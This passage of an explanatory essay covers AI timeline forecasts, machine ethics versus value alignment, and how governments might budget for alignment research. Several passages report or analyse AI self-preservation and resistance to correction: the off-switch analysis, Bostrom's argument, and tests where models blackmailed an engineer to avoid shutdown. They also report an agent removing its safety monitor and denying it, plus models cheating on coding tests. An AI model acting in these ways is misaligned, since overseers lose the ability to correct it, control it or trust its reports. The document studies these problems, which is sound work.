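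Revenue is an exception, having grown faster than almost everyone expected. Even *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios, projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month. Customers can evidently spend a great deal on AI before it shows up in national growth figures. Results were also mixed in an earlier Metaculus tournament. Its participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

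Company leaders have mostly expected advances a little too soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, this was far from true of programming in general. Todd suggests multiplying leaders' timelines by one to three, so a forecast of six months becomes six to eighteen.

In January 2025, the leaders forecast that AGI was two to five years away. If the same correction held over longer periods, that range would become two to fifteen years, or 2027 to 2040. Nobody has tested the correction over such periods, and a missing research idea could cause a much longer delay than a slow product launch. Some of the leaders' bolder claims have not reached their deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman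 agreeing that two or three people with AI could run a billion-dollar company within about two and a half years.

### From two years to fifty

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. Epoch AI found something similar among the newsletter readers. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

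Forecasters can agree about benchmarks and disagree about AGI. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil have both expected AI to improve quickly on benchmarks, but Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how much work remains before AGI. If two forecasters predict the same score for next year, we can't use the result to judge whose forecast for the following decades is more credible.

Long forecasts are also too rare to score properly. AI research began in 1956, so only one complete fifty-year period has passed. Michie's poll is one of the few tests, and few people would say that human-level AI had arrived by its median date, 2022, but one miss of unknown size is not enough to judge a forecasting method.

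Judging by the short-run record, the recent trend is a better starting point than any individual's opinion for forecasting a benchmark one or two years ahead, and a group's median forecast is better than most of its members' forecasts. Superforecasters have not shown that they forecast AI better than specialists, so their record in geopolitics is no reason to prefer their date for AGI. Company leaders' predictions about the next year or two are worth taking seriously, with some delay added to their dates.

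The implications of the mathematical result for AGI are less clear. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to solve a famous open problem slightly later than HLMI, but the solution came first. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest task, and the early solution alone doesn't justify a much earlier date. A solution to Navier–Stokes brings HLMI closer only if mathematics was among the last obstacles, or if the same abilities help AI overcome the others.

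## Machine ethics now or value alignment for the long run

Researchers have to choose what to work on before forecasters agree. Work in machine ethics started from the decisions that robots and software would soon have to make, while work in value alignment started from what might go wrong once machines were far more capable than their designers. The two programmes developed mostly separately, with different methods and different ideas of what makes a machine good.

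### Teaching a machine right from wrong

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2008 book, *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, was an early attempt to map machine ethics. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, Wallach uses the philosopher James Moor's categories to explain which machines the field covers. Some machines have ethical effects without making moral decisions. For example, replacing human jockeys with robots in some camel races affects the jockeys' safety and livelihoods. An "explicit moral agent" makes moral decisions itself, and Wallach and Allen asked how engineers could build one.

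Wallach and Allen sort the methods by where the ethics comes from. A top-down designer programs the machine to follow an ethical theory or a set of rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Asimov's stories illustrate the usual problem, that rules conflict or turn out to be too vague. A single rule to do whatever has the best consequences doesn't help much, because a machine could go on calculating consequences forever. A bottom-up designer lets the machine learn from cases or feedback, somewhat as children do. Such a machine may cope with situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but its designers can't easily tell what it has learned, and it may pick up people's prejudices. Wallach and Allen expected that a good moral machine would need both methods.

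One way to mix them draws on virtue ethics, which emphasizes character more than rules. A designer can name a virtue such as honesty in advance and let the machine acquire it through practice. Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, noted that several people had recommended this approach but hardly anyone had tried to build such a machine.

In the mid-2000s the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a small mixed system for a dilemma in medical care. A patient refuses a treatment, and the carer must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons' method had three steps:

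1. Take a short list of duties from medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, and respect the patient's autonomy.
2. Score how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from +2 to −2.
3. Give a learning program some cases on which ethicists agree, and have it find a rule that fits them.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a deadly infection, because of an irrational fear of medicines. The scores might be:

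| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The program derived a rule from four cases. Under this rule, the carer should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or seriously neglect the patient's good. The carer should therefore try again in the antibiotic case, but would accept the refusal under the rule if the patient had understood the risks and refused for religious reasons. The Andersons found that the rule also gave the answer ethicists agreed on in the 14 other possible cases where one action was better. They later put a similar principle into a small robot that reminds people to take their medicine and decides when to alert a doctor.

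Anyone can read this rule and check it against every case, which is a great advantage, but only because the dilemma is so small. The program cannot take account of anything outside its three duties, such as a second patient who needs the carer's time, and people still have to supply the scores.

### Why a slightly wrong goal can be dangerous

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be sure they gave it the right purpose. Nick Bostrom developed this worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a machine could be brilliant and still pursue something people would consider pointless or terrible.

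The danger grows with an AI's capability even if its goal stays the same. In a hypothetical care home, 100 staff hours are divided between giving medicine and keeping residents company. The residents' benefit is the square root of the hours spent on medicine plus the square root of the hours spent on company, so each extra hour of either adds less than the last. The home has an AI manager whose goal is based only on the medicine.

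| Manager | Hours on medicine | Hours on company | Residents' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original schedule) | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Weak: can move five hours | 55 | 45 | 14.1 |
| Strong: can move all of them | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The weak manager reduces the residents' benefit by about 0.1%, which nobody would notice, while the strong one reduces it by 29%, although its goal is no more mistaken. Stuart Russell has pointed out more generally that a system which optimises only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes.

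Bostrom adds that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to stay switched on, protect the goal from changes and acquire resources. The strong manager might therefore resist the staff's attempts to correct it. It might also behave well during tests to gain more control of the schedule. Today's language models have no single written goal to maximise, so the argument applies to them less directly. Researchers would have to test whether training gives them something similar.

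In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes that designers stop giving machines fixed goals. A machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as its main evidence about them. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that this uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction.

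Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let the owner decide whether to switch it off:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points if she always stops bad plans and allows good ones.

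In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the plan to a perfectly rational owner, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of letting her decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. So the robot never does worse by deferring to such an owner.

Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e* points, which beats acting at once as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. But if the robot becomes 95% sure that its plan is good, acting is worth 9 points and deferring 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot will ignore an owner who is wrong more than 5% of the time. Its reason to accept correction weakens as it learns. That is reasonable if the robot has learned well, but people most need to be able to switch a machine off when it is confident and wrong.

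People's preferences also conflict. Russell accepts that a machine serving many people needs some way to weigh one person's wishes against another's. How to weigh them is a question for moral philosophy, so value alignment still requires some machine ethics, even though Russell doesn't want to give machines moral values of their own.

### Preferences or character

In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Vallor (2020) criticise value alignment for relying on ideas such as utility functions, system goals and agents' preferences. These ideas suit computers but have no ethical significance in themselves. For example, a utility function can rank flavours of ice cream as easily as acts of cruelty. Wallach and Vallor argue that human-level and superintelligent AI could be safe and beneficial only if it had something like virtue or moral character, which they consider a better long-term goal for safety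 research than value alignment.

Their proposal departs from the usual division of labour by recommending machine ethics as a way to make superintelligence safe, as well as to improve today's products. In the care home example, if relatives and staff want to sedate a noisy resident, a machine that adds up preferences would protect the resident only if the resident's wishes outweighed everyone else's. A machine with good character would treat sedating someone for other people's convenience as wrong, however many of them prefer it.

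Russell's framework supports the reply that a machine convinced of its own good character may stop listening. The relatives may know something it doesn't, for example that the resident is in pain and can't say so, and an uncertain machine has a reason to find out. Virtuous people are also willing to hear that they are wrong, so Wallach and Vallor could count that willingness among the virtues. Engineers would still have to check that the machine really had it, and a machine that only pretends to be virtuous may pass the same tests.

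### Which priorities depend on timing

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) shows that people work on machine ethics only partly because they expect AGI late, and on value alignment only partly because they expect it soon.

Some priorities depend on beliefs about timing. If AI will improve slowly, people have time to solve today's problems first, but if it is about to improve very quickly, preparation is urgent. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, since nobody had set foot there. Russell replied that humanity was more like a group planning to move to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

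Ng's comparison combines two objections, that advanced AI is far away and that nobody can usefully study a problem before knowing what it looks like. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) describe a similar view, that future systems or laws will be too different for present work to remain useful, but they doubt that many people hold it firmly. This view has become harder to defend because researchers can now watch AI agents evade monitoring and can test ways to prevent it. This work would be useful even if AGI were fifty years away, as long as AGI resembled the agents they study.

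Other priorities do not depend on timing. Someone who believes that society should help the worst off first, or that we owe more to people alive today than to future generations, has a reason to work on unfair algorithms whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2128. Conversely, Bostrom's argument never assumed that superintelligence was near. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that his real disagreement with Oren Etzioni, who used the poll of AAAI Fellows against him, was about how important and tractable the problem was.

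New evidence about timelines should therefore change only some people's priorities. If METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast holds up, someone who set alignment aside because they thought AGI was remote ought to reconsider, but the finding is no reason for people to stop working on unfair lending software if they do it because poor borrowers are suffering now.

The usual labels, "near-term" for ethics and "long-term" for alignment, hide this and no longer fit the forecasts. Bias and discrimination will probably still be problems decades from now, while the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

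### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

The two camps also disagree about which risks deserve attention. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The following month *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and a *Washington Post* article from a week later that called the danger purely hypothetical. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar complaint that year. Critics also argue that the subject suits technology companies, because a company accused of discrimination today might prefer to discuss what its products could do in the future.

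Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of this charge, that warnings about catastrophe make the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
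- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for all three topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

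The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risks. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If these headlines also distracted people, ratings of *immediate* harms should have fallen. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on those ratings, with p-values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses (a low value means that chance is an unlikely explanation):

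| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes was negative. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. Participants in every group also thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them.

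This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because participants can give every risk a ten, while parliaments have limited time for debate and foundations have limited money. Participants also read only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news coverage, and gave their ratings soon afterwards. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

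Warnings about extinction may attract less public attention than present harms do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to engage the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They find that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, people who want action on superintelligence may depend on public concern about present harms more than that concern depends on them.

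Both concerns can also justify the same laws. An article in Lawfare argues that dealing with serious harms of either kind requires oversight of an AI system at every major stage, from design and training to changes made after release. A regulator with the power to inspect a model for discrimination would be better prepared to inspect it for dangerous abilities. But research money for one concern may not help the other, and a fixed budget would still have to be divided between them.

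### Attempts at reconciliation

Several researchers have tried to end the quarrel. Seth Baum's *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018) calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", and argues that the more important division is between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and those who do so to benefit society. Baum wants presentists and futurists to work together to enlarge the second group. He also recommends technical research and policies that would make any AI more beneficial, and suggests often framing them around present systems, because more people are interested in those.

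While Baum looks for a common cause, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the subjects themselves are connected, and that it is a mistake to treat issues such as privacy and bias as separate from the risks of broad superhuman abilities.

Prunkl and Whittlestone explain why people make this mistake. They split the distinction between "near" and "long" into four dimensions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its impacts lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree. The dimensions separate cases that the two labels run together:

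| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot wrongly overrides a patient's refusal | Current | Immediate | High | Low |
| Unfair software makes inequality permanent | Current | Far ahead | Medium | High |
| An AI agent disables its own safety monitor | Current | Immediate, perhaps with worse to follow | Medium | Unclear |
| A superintelligence pursues a wrong goal | Far more advanced | Unclear | Low | Very high |

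The two cases in the middle fit neither label, and Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would therefore neglect such cases. They also wanted more work on the medium term, which in 2020 meant the next five to ten years and is now under way.

Stix and Maas want the two sides to cooperate without agreeing on the underlying questions. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people support the same practical measure for different reasons. It suits disputes that nobody can settle soon but that concern urgent practical problems. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. Stix and Maas warn that a divided field loses influence, as nanotechnology researchers did after a bitter public debate in 2003, whereas scientists who worked together helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A few chosen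 examples can't prove this pattern, and treaties have many causes. Such agreements also work only for measures that both sides want, such as independent testing of AI systems, and when the two sides compete for the same grant, they still have to argue about what matters more.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend separating the evaluation of risk from the politics of risk. A person can think that superintelligence might be dangerous and still object when a company uses the subject to escape scrutiny of its current products. That objection concerns the company's conduct and is not evidence of how large the danger is. The *Nature* editorial would have been clearer if it had kept the two apart.

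### How far practice has merged the two

AI companies now face both problems in the same product. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls this value alignment and wants models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining faithful to what people intend. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this is because models increasingly act in situations their instructions don't cover.

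The Spec combines the two traditions. Honesty, care for the people affected and respect for social norms could all come from a machine ethics textbook. Faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, is closer to Russell's proposal. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example in which a user wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. The model must also support people's efforts to oversee it, correct it and shut it down. OpenAI states these requirements as principles, whereas Russell hoped the machine's uncertainty would give it a reason to behave this way.

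OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

Anthropic relies more on character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and regrets that OpenAI removed instructions such as "love humanity" along with its style guidance. The two companies are thus trying different answers to the question Wallach and Vallor raised, though neither relies only on rules or only on character.

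Some evidence on whether moral education makes AI safer comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario in order to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in different ways and measured how often they blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in such tests. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

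| Training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of the following | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Good advice to *users* who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

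Training on examples of correct behaviour had little effect unless they included the reasons for it. Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the tests, even though a human faced the dilemma in the advice. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

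Kutasov and colleagues think the models were behaving like AIs in science fiction. The models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story, and they misbehaved more when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. In Bostrom's explanation, by contrast, a machine protects itself because doing so serves its goal. But some of the models' reasoning resembles Bostrom's explanation. One model wrote that it had to prevent its shutdown because it could not pursue its assigned goal afterwards. Whichever explanation is right, a method from machine ethics reduced a kind of behaviour that alignment researchers had long feared.

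The tests cover only a few invented situations, and most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and they say that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.

### What remains distinct

The Andersons could check their rule against every case because ethicists knew the right answers. The hardest part of value alignment is handling cases where people can't check the answers because the machine understands the situation better than they do. Kutasov and colleagues concede that their audits can't rule out that a current model would choose to do something catastrophic in untested circumstances. Engineers can usually repair a care robot after it makes a mistake. If a superintelligence resisted correction, people might not get a second chance, so this part of the work needs to be done before one is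 built, and nobody knows when that might happen.

The programmes also differ on what a machine should do when it thinks the people in charge are wrong. A full moral agent would sometimes refuse to stop when told to. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other ethical values if the two conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue independently. Both companies want models with good values but do not yet trust those values enough to let the models override people. That is sensible while nobody can verify what a model values, but it makes the model's conduct depend also on the ethics of whoever oversees it.

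Some alignment failures have little to do with moral knowledge. A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks because cheating earns a high score may be able to distinguish cheating from honest work, and Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would prevent this kind of cheating. Some ethical problems also remain even when a machine does exactly what its owner wants. A landlord could use an obedient AI to turn away tenants of a certain religion, and a care home with a flawless robot would still have to decide whether its residents should have human company.

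## Planning when experts disagree

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably fully automate AI research in 2027, while Robin Hanson expects no AGI until 2150. Governments and funders have to set budgets for alignment research now, without knowing who is right. They can often still choose well, because many decisions would be the same under either forecast.

### When to start

Long-run alignment work is worth starting now if

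p × L > C

Here *p* is the chance that people will need the results before others would have finished the work anyway, *L* is the loss that an early start would prevent in that case, and *C* is the cost. Starting early is worthwhile for anyone who thinks *p* is higher than the break-even probability, *C*/*L*.

The figures in this example are illustrative. A government is considering a $1 billion programme to study how people can supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Without it, other researchers would finish the same work in twenty years. If AGI arrives before then, the programme would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, perhaps by cutting the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The programme therefore breaks even if the chance of AGI arriving within twenty years is 20%.

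One camp of advisers gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and another gives it 60%. With equal weights, the chance is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%

The expected benefit is 0.35 × $5 billion, or $1.75 billion, so the government should start. If it had used only the sceptics' forecast, which implies an expected benefit of $0.5 billion, it would have decided not to start.

### Which disagreements change the decision

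If the sceptical camp gets weight *w*, the combined chance is 60% − 50% × *w*. This falls to 20% when *w* is 0.8, so the government should start the programme unless it gives the sceptics more than four times as much weight as the other camp. Advisers don't need to settle whether the weights should be 50:50 or 70:30, because the combined chance is above 20% either way.

The size of the benefit matters more:

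| Loss averted | Break-even | Sceptical camp (10%) | Equal weights (35%) | Early camp (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 67% | Don't start | Don't start | Don't start |
| $2.5 billion | 40% | Don't start | Don't start | Start |
| $5 billion | 20% | Don't start | Start | Start |
| $20 billion | 5% | Start | Start | Start |

The two camps give different advice only if the programme would avert between about $1.7 billion and $10 billion in damage. Their forecasts differ by a factor of six, but estimates of the benefit could easily differ by a factor of a thousand, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research reduces the chance of a disaster. Experiments that show which alignment methods work may therefore be more useful to this government than another survey about arrival dates.

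So far the example has assumed that the programme helps from its first day. If it takes several years, it comes too late for AGI that arrives in the meantime. Suppose the early camp gives AGI a 10% chance within two years, 25% within five and 45% within ten, while the sceptical camp gives 0%, 1% and 3%. Only arrivals between the end of the programme and the twenty-year mark now count:

| Programme takes | Sceptical camp | Early camp | Equal weights | Decision at a 20% break-even |
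|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 50% | 30% | Start |
| 5 years | 9% | 35% | 22% | Start, narrowly |
| 10 years | 7% | 15% | 11% | Don't start |

The camps nearly agree on a ten-year programme. The people most worried about AGI have good reason to reject slow projects, because they expect AGI to arrive before those projects finish. The numbers would be less stark if half-finished work were useful. A slow programme would also look better if other researchers needed forty years instead of twenty, because it could then help with AGI that arrived in the 2050s.

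Lead times also mean that small differences between early dates can matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's April 2026 review, calls the choice between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That is true for a government deciding whether to prepare at all, but a two-year project that starts now would be ready in time for AGI in 2030 but not in 2027.

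### How much weight each camp deserves

If the government thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, it should act on the 35% average until it learns more. Neither camp believes that figure, and it is wrong if one camp is right, but it describes the government's own uncertainty. Because the average hides the two original forecasts, the government should also keep a record of them in case new evidence favours one.

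Finding the right expert would also remove only part of the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer.

The method of averaging can matter too. The geometric mean of the two camps' odds gives about 29% instead of 35%, still above the break-even. A simple weighted average makes sense if the government thinks one camp has the right model but doesn't know which. The geometric mean gives more weight to confident forecasters, so it makes sense only if the government has some reason to trust their confidence.

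There is little evidence for choosing precise weights. The RAND review finds no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more here. Recent forecasting errors are a reason to move some weight towards the early camp. The Forecasting Research Institute's median panelist predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, and the institute concluded soon afterwards that this substantially underestimated progress. But the shift should be modest, because Epoch AI found that people with early and late dates for HLMI predicted 2025 benchmark results about equally well.

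It would be a mistake to judge a view by how many experts hold it, because a thousand employees who have seen the same internal results, or a thousand academics who have read the same sceptical essay, don't provide a thousand independent opinions.

### When to wait for evidence

Waiting is worthwhile only if the government might learn something that would change its decision. Suppose it could wait two years to see whether AI agents, given only a research question, can write a paper that expert reviewers accept. The early camp gives this a 50% chance and the sceptical camp 10%.

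If the agents succeed, the early camp's weight rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, and the combined chance of AGI within twenty years rises to 52%. If they fail, the early camp's weight falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, and the combined chance falls to 28%. This assumes neither camp changes its own forecast. Both results are above the 20% break-even, so the government would start the programme either way, and waiting would only delay it by two years.

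If the break-even were 40%, the same evidence would be valuable, because the government would not start at 35% but would if the agents succeeded. Waiting makes most sense when the evidence will arrive soon and the action is expensive or hard to reverse, as a ban on large training runs would be. It makes less sense for hiring a few people who can interpret the evidence when it comes.

### Present harms and a fixed budget

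Some critics object to spending on AGI because the harms of existing AI are certain. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract society from these harms. Such scenarios do not seem to reduce public concern about existing harms, but money spent on AGI is not available to address them.

Suppose that spending $1 billion to prevent unfair decisions by lending and housing software would certainly avert $2 billion of harm. If the government can afford both this programme and alignment, it should fund both. If it has only $1 billion, it should choose alignment only if that would avert more than $2 billion on average, which raises the break-even probability to 2/5, or 40%. At 35%, it should fund the software programme. If it accepted the early camp's 60%, it would expect alignment to avert $3 billion and should fund that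 instead, even though the benefit is less certain.

It rarely makes sense to spend everything on one programme, because the first grants usually go to the best projects and later ones achieve less. Suppose the benefit of each programme rises with the square root of its share of the money. The best share for alignment, *x*, then satisfies

x/(1 − x) = (5p/2)²

where 5*p* and 2 are the benefits, in billions of dollars, of spending the whole budget on alignment and on present harms respectively.

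| Chance of AGI within twenty years | Share for alignment | Share for present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 94% |
| 35% | 43% | 57% |
| 60% | 69% | 31% |

The two camps want very different budgets, but both would fund some of each kind of work. The exact shares depend on the square-root assumption, and a project that achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size would need a different calculation.

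Some work, such as independent testing of AI systems, is useful whether AGI is three years away or fifty. The value of other work depends more on the date. An emergency plan for a model that escapes its developer's control next year has to rely on existing laws and staff, and may be out of date by 2040. A new doctoral programme would produce few researchers before 2032, so it would mainly help if AGI arrives later. Toby Ord argues for spreading probability over several decades, which is a reason to fund some preparation for early arrival and some for late arrival.

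### Tiny chances and unknown systems

People can abuse the rule by assuming an enormous *L*. If someone claims a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting a $10²¹ loss, the expected benefit is $1 trillion, and the rule seems to justify almost any budget. The RAND review similarly criticizes the argument that preparing too little is always worse than preparing too much, because anyone can use it to defend every extra dollar of safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

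Most forecasts, including the sceptical camp's, give AGI more than a tiny chance of arriving. MIT Sloan reports a study in which 272 experts from several countries rated AI's catastrophic risks far above the levels that people normally tolerate. The tiny number in the example is the programme's *effect*, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of disaster. A government should demand evidence for that number, and it should be suspicious of any project that is justified only by multiplying a guess by an astronomical loss.

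The calculation should also include the chance that a project makes things worse. For example, research that makes AI more obedient might lead companies to release dangerous systems sooner. If the possible loss is astronomical, even a tiny chance of this could outweigh the hoped-for benefit, and the calculation then doesn't help in deciding for or against the project.

Early work may also be useless because future systems will be too different. The government can account for this by multiplying the benefit by the chance that the work will still apply. In the original example, the programme is still worthwhile if that chance is above 1/1.75, or about 57%. That threshold is hard to meet for a technique that depends on the details of today's language models.

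However, the usefulness of early work depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives within five years, it will probably be developed from existing systems, so work on those systems is most likely to apply when there is least time to start again. If it arrives much later by a new method, techniques developed for existing systems may be wasted, but trained researchers and testing laboratories will probably still be useful.

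### The advice in RAND's review

RAND advises using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than planning around one date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and RAND thinks governments should prepare for AGI in the same way. It prioritises investments that are useful in many scenarios, such as government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, tracking of AI's abilities and international forums.

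The review describes the harms of preparing too late and too early. A government that prepares too late may face dangerous systems without safeguards. One that prepares too early may impose rules that only large companies can afford to follow, restrict open-source software, weaken the use of AI for defence, and discourage research that nobody will know about. These harms make regulation different from the research programme in the example. If the programme's true cost were $2 billion instead of $1 billion, its break-even would double to 40% and the government would reject it.

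RAND recommends a different kind of evidence for each kind of policy:

- Security measures should respond to what AI can do before its release, and governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Help for workers can respond to actual job losses and falling wages. But governments need to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining in advance, because setting them up takes years.
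- Support for AI research and infrastructure should continue whatever the timeline.

The last recommendation is the most questionable. RAND itself warns that predicting an early date attracts money and talent that may bring AGI closer. Public money for larger data centres could also speed up its arrival, so people who think faster progress is dangerous have no reason to regard this spending as neutral between timelines.

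RAND also wants governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider a plan. Its examples are AI that completes several-week software projects without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first is close. Leading public models could complete week-long software tasks about half the time in November 2026, and one more doubling of task length would bring that to two weeks in the first half of 2027. How close the second is depends on how people measure it. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the short research tasks that staff give them, but people still choose the tasks.

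Even so, RAND cautions against treating such events as automatic triggers for a response. AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without a dramatic change in policy, and people argue about what each one means. A review date fixed in law might be more reliable than an announced threshold, because officials could not avoid the review by disputing whether AI had crossed a threshold.

According to RAND, language models drafted most of the review, while human researchers directed and checked it. The review repeats at least one old error, Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions of AGI looked the same as amateurs', which Grace had shown to be a mistake ten years earlier. The main advice doesn't depend on that finding. A bigger limitation, which RAND acknowledges, is that many of the review's preparations would not be ready in time if AGI arrived within one to four years.

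### Preparing to slow down

One response to a shortage of time is to try to gain more. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It now has 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

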